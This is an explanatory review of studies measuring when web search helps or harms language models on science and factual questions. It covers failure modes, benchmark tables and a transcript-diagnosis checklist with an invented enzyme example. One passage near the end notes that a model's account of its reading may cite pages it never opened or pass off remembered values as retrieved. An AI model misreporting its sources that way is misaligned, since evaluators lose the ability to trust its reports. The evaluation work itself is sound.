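A model can find a page containing the evidence it needs and still give the wrong answer. *SearchAuditor* (2026) examined why eight search agents failed at long search tasks. In 25% of the failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in text the agent had retrieved. Only 22.8% of the failures happened because the agent never retrieved the decisive evidence.

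In the formula for the retrieval gain, *u* is lower when the model fails to use a good source. Retrieved text can also lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, which raises *h*. Distinguishing either effect from ordinary variation between runs requires looking at individual answers and the steps that led to them.

### Questions about experimental figures

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Science Edge Evaluation* for 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. The questions are about experimental evidence such as spectra, gels and microscope images, and the researchers removed or revised any question that a model could answer from the text alone.

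Eleven models answered the questions with and without tools. Ten could search the web and run code, while Gemini 4 Argon could only search. The models chose whether to use the tools. The table shows how many answers changed and, in parentheses, how many of those changes the researchers attributed to tools.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Corrections | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 56.1% | 58 (4) | 45 (1) |
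| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 54.5% | 64 (48) | 50 (21) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 53.8% | 53 (42) | 52 (20) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.7% | 52.7% | 113 (101) | 68 (50) |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.3% | 48.9% | 127 (103) | 42 (19) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.4% | 48.1% | 80 (24) | 38 (8) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 41.8% | 47.8% | 101 (84) | 43 (25) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 47.0% | 95 (24) | 74 (15) |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 36.6% | 45.5% | 174 (122) | 95 (42) |
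| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38.6% | 43.5% | 132 (75) | 77 (28) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.9% | 40.8% | 153 (81) | 97 (21) |

Every model scored higher with tools, but the three strongest gained very little. The best score rose from 54.9% to 56.1%, a gain of 13 questions (paired 95% interval about −0.6 to 2.9 percentage points). The researchers attributed only four of Gemini 4 Argon's corrections to search, so most of its gain probably came from variation between runs. Qwen3.8 Flash gained the most, rising from 36.6% to 45.5%.

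To assign causes, the researchers gave another model the question, the correct answer, both responses and the log of tool calls. That model identified the step that accounted for the difference between the responses, assessed whether a tool had contributed substantially, and proposed a category. Experts checked each proposal and revised it where necessary. They could see the proposed explanation and knew which response was correct, so their judgments were not independent.

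The totals suggest that this process separated most of the tools' effects from chance. The researchers attributed 708 of the 1,150 corrections and 250 of the 681 regressions to tools. The remaining 442 corrections and 431 regressions are close to the even split that random variation would produce. Counting all 681 regressions as harm from tools would therefore overstate that harm almost threefold. The split is less even for some models. GPT-6 Astra had 11 unattributed corrections and 32 unattributed regressions, so the process may have missed some cases where tools harmed its answers.

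The researchers could sort 706 of the tool-related corrections into four categories: retrieving a fact (48.2%), analyzing an image with code (37.3%), checking information by search (10.5%) and calculating with code (4.1%). More than two fifths of these corrections therefore came from code rather than retrieval.

Of 247 categorized regressions, 47.8% were failures to integrate evidence. In these cases, the model relied too much on retrieved information or weighed it badly against the experimental evidence in the question. For example, a web page may describe how a protein usually behaves, while the gel in the question shows an exception. In 25.1% of regressions, the model chose an unsuitable action, such as the wrong way to process an image. In 16.6%, it misread what a tool returned, and in 10.5%, it kept working unproductively or failed to stop.

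Differences between the test setups make the size of the gains uncertain. The runs with and without tools sometimes used different interfaces. Qwen3.8 Flash gained 8.9 points over its main no-tools score, but 7.1 over the separate no-tools run that the researchers used to assign causes. For GPT-5.5, the surviving records don't show whether both runs used the same reasoning effort. Another file of its no-tools answers contains 16 more correct ones, and using that file would reduce its gain from 7.6 points to 6.2.

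### Answering without opening the page

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied what models do with search results when their own knowledge is out of date. In one test, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search and opened none of the 18 results. It answered yes and cited an old article on PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss five months earlier.

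The study used 225 facts that had changed after the models' training cutoffs, covering athletes' clubs, company results and officers, deaths, drug labels and chemical classifications. These are factual look-ups, not scientific reasoning tasks, but they make it easy to see whether a model used new evidence or repeated an outdated answer.

In the controlled part of the study, Luna and six setups of open-weight models received the same ten search results for each fact. The results always included the page with the current information, which the models could open. Search raised accuracy at judging claims by 27 to 42 points, so the models usually benefited from the evidence.

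They gave outdated answers in 6.4% of runs where they opened no page and 1.5% of runs where they opened at least one (25 of 1,622). The page they opened did not always have the current information, so the rate after opening the right page could be different.

The models chose when to open pages, so opening them may not explain the whole difference. At least 53 of the 87 outdated answers that models gave without opening a page were to questions about sports. For sports, the previews contained the current club for 72% of the facts and the old club for 70%, so a model that read only the previews often saw both.

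A further experiment more directly tested the effect of reading. Three models judged 50 outdated claims, each naming an athlete's former club. The models either had to find the athlete's Wikipedia page among the search results or received it in the prompt. The table shows how often they accepted the claims.

| Model | Page among search results | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
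| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

gemma-4-31b had opened no page in any of its 14 failures, and supplying the page eliminated them. qwen3-8b still accepted 16% of the outdated claims with the correct page in its prompt, so for this small model, getting the page was only part of the problem.

Walters and colleagues also examined the internal states of these three models as they chose between an athlete's old and new clubs. The prompts stated the old club as a known fact, and some also included a page naming the new one. Even when a model gave the wrong answer, the page had increased its internal support for the new club, but had not reduced its support for the old one enough to change the answer. Prompts that don't assert the wrong answer might lead to fewer of these errors.

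Repeating the question sometimes helped. In a normal search, the question comes first and thousands of words of retrieved text may follow it. The researchers reran 157 failed attempts to find the one outdated line in a list of facts, this time repeating the full prompt after each page the model opened. The models succeeded in 41 of the reruns (26%). gemma-4-31b succeeded in only one of its 22, perhaps because it often opened no page and so never received the repeated prompt.

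Some of the 41 might have succeeded on a second attempt even without the reminder, although the researchers had turned off most randomness where the provider allowed it. They don't report a rerun without the reminder.

Relying on previews is probably a bigger problem in science than in sports. An athlete's current club is usually in the first line of a Wikipedia page, while a measurement may be in a table near the end of a paper. The drug label questions are closer to the scientific case, and the previews contained the current information for only 8% of them.

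### Noisy and conflicting results

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SealQA*, wrote questions for which a web search tends to return conflicting or unhelpful pages. About a quarter concern science and technology, and most of the others cover subjects such as sport, entertainment and politics. The full set, Seal-Hard, has 254 questions, including 111 particularly difficult ones called Seal-0.

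With search, GPT-5's score on Seal-Hard rose from 37.8% to 63.8%, but DeepSeek-R1's fell from 22.4% to 11.0%. DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model, must have lost at least half of the answers it had gotten right without search (*h* ≥ 0.51).

Most of the damage was to DeepSeek-R1's existing knowledge. On facts that never change, its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2%. On facts that usually change within a year, it rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%.

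The way each model received search results may explain part of this difference. GPT-5 used ChatGPT's built-in search, while the researchers put Google results directly into DeepSeek-R1's prompt. They tried both methods with GPT-4.1, whose score rose by 5.5 points with built-in search but fell by 0.4 with results in the prompt. GPT-5 may also have benefited from leaked answers, since the researchers tested it after publishing the questions.

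Pham and colleagues report that uniformly unhelpful results hurt performance more than conflicting ones, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek-R1 lost 11.8 points on questions with unhelpful results and 11.1 on those with conflicting results, a difference of less than one question. GPT-4.1 gained 3.7 points with unhelpful results and 6.9 with conflicting ones, also a difference of only a few questions.

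Removing the misleading pages helped much more. GPT-4.1 answered 20.5% of the questions correctly with search and 48.0% when it received only a page that supported the right answer. It still missed more than half with that page, so bad search results were not its only difficulty. People found the questions hard too. Five researchers with unlimited access to Google averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions, and 50.4% when given five pages, one of which had the answer.

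More reasoning did not reliably improve the results. On Seal-0, OpenAI's o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4% at low, medium and high effort. Seal-0 has 111 questions, so the drop from medium to high is only three questions, too few to show that the extra reasoning was harmful.

Scores on Seal-0 have risen since the original tests. GPT-5 reached 43.2% with search in the paper. LLM Stats' *Seal-0*, an online table of scores, now lists Kimi K2.5 at 57.4%. These later scores have no matching closed-book scores, so the gain from search is unknown.

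### When the model already has the paper

Retrieval can also fail because it returns text the model already has. In *ELAIPBench*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave models 403 multiple-choice questions about 137 artificial intelligence papers, with the full paper in the prompt. They then added either five passages from the same paper or five web pages found by searching for the question and the paper's title.

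The passages from the paper lowered accuracy. They contained no new information, so they could help only by drawing the model's attention to the right parts of the paper, and the retrieval systems often chose the wrong parts. The questions were also designed to make this kind of search difficult. Their writers had to avoid questions that a reader could answer by matching keywords, and write ones that required reasoning, summarizing or combining information from different sections.

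Web pages improved results slightly at best, for models such as GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nearly all the pages were other research papers, so a model had to understand several papers at once, even though the one in its prompt was enough to answer the question.

A problem with the hardest questions may also have hidden some of the benefit of retrieval. Dai and colleagues classified 209 questions as hard because the person checking them chose the wrong answer. None of the 21 model setups in the main test answered more than two of these correctly, fewer than random guessing should get. Some of the reference answers or the scoring may be wrong. If so, retrieval could not have improved the score on about half the test.

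The experiment shows that adding extracts to a complete document can make the answer worse, a risk for systems that supply both. It doesn't show how much retrieval helps a model that lacks the paper.

The extra text from retrieval may be a particular problem for small models. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) reports that small models' answers to questions about several papers received slightly higher grades without retrieval. But the models needed retrieval to provide citations that a reader could check, a benefit that a single quality score can miss.

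### How long to keep searching

A higher search limit gives a model more chances to find the right page, but also more text to sort through. In *PaperMind*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied the limit for questions that require combining a research paper with its references or other outside sources. Scores rose most when the limit increased from four tool calls to six, rose slightly from six to eight, and fell slightly at ten.

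The limit covers every tool call, including those that read the original paper, so six calls can include far fewer than six searches. The researchers suggest that too much retrieved text dilutes the useful evidence. They tested older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini, and current ones may handle more text before their scores stop rising.

Zhao and colleagues also told two models which outside sources to use. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average grade from 2.99 to 3.75 on a five-point scale. The average grade of Qwen3-VL-4B, a much smaller model, rose only from 2.45 to 2.68. Choosing sources seems to have been a bigger obstacle for the larger model. The paper also reports that Gemini's average word-overlap score improved, but this is inconsistent with its scores for individual subjects, which all fell.

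Models also often stop too early. In another *PaperMind* task, answering reviewers' questions about a paper, Qwen3-VL-4B's most frequent error was taking too few steps. It averaged only 2.27 per question.

*SearchAuditor* found that agents that searched more tended to fail for different reasons than those that searched less. Missing evidence accounted for 29% to 33% of failures among the agents that searched least, but 16% to 19% among those that searched most. A larger share of the heavier searchers' failures came from mishandling possible answers or overlooking a condition in the question. These are shares of failures, so they don't show whether heavier searchers failed more often overall.

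*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that after agents first found a document with evidence for the answer, 58% to 74% of their later search episodes, depending on the agent, added no new evidence.

Search can also lead a model to answer when it should decline. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search generally improves accuracy on answerable questions but makes models worse at declining unanswerable ones. Irrelevant results increase unnecessary searching, while retrieved evidence against a claim makes models more likely to decline. An evaluator who tests only answerable questions will miss this effect.

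### Reading a transcript

Two models can make the same mistake for different reasons. When Pagadala and colleagues planted a wrong guess in the conversation, Qwen3.5 adopted it in ten runs and Nemotron in 21. Qwen3.5's searches returned the correct page in eight of those ten runs, but it opened the page in only three. Nemotron's searches never returned the page. A better search engine might have helped Nemotron, but Qwen3.5 mainly needed to open the page it had found.

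An evaluator can find such differences by asking five questions about each transcript. The last column gives a test that can check the explanation.

| Question | What to look for | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Did the search surface the source? | The paper's title or address in the results | Search for the exact title |
| Did the model open it? | A request for the page and the text returned | Put the relevant text in the prompt |
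| Did it understand the source? | The right value, with its units and conditions | Ask only for that value, with the text supplied |
| Did it apply the information? | Correct use of the value in the final answer | Supply the value and ask the original question |
| Did it stop in time? | What happened after it had enough evidence | Remove search at that point and rerun |

The evaluator should read the text the tool returned as well as the list of opened pages, because the tool may have returned only part of a paper. The model's own account of what it read is less reliable. It may cite a page it never opened, or give a value from its training data that appears to come from a page it read.

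When several things go wrong, *SGR-Bench* (2026), which includes a manual review of 176 transcripts, treats the earliest mistake from which the agent did not recover as the main cause. A bad first query doesn't count if a later search finds the right paper.

Suppose a question asks for an enzyme's half-life at 50 °C in a particular solution. The correct answer is 35 minutes, and the model gets it wrong without search. With search, the invented transcript runs as follows:

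1. The model searches for the enzyme and temperature. The source paper is third in the results.
2. It opens the paper and receives a table giving a decay rate of 0.020 per minute under the right conditions.
3. It correctly calculates the half-life as 0.693 / 0.020, or about 35 minutes.
4. It searches again to check the result and opens a supplier's page, which gives 90 minutes for a chemically stabilized version of the enzyme.
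5. It decides that the supplier's figure is more reliable and answers 90 minutes.

The search found the source, and the model opened it, understood the table and worked out the correct answer. But in step 5 the model applied a figure for a different form of the enzyme, which made its final result wrong. The main cause of the error was therefore a failure to apply the evidence correctly. The score doesn't reflect the difference search made, because the model was wrong both times.

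The second search made this mistake possible, but checking a result is reasonable, and the supplier's page would have been harmless if the model had detected the difference. To test whether stopping earlier would help, the evaluator could restart the model from the end of step 3, ten times with search turned off and ten times with it available. If the model answers 35 minutes in nine of the runs without search but only four of the runs with it, continued searching is probably lowering its accuracy on this question. The evaluator would need to repeat the test on other questions before setting a lower search limit, because that limit could prevent the model from catching real errors on them.
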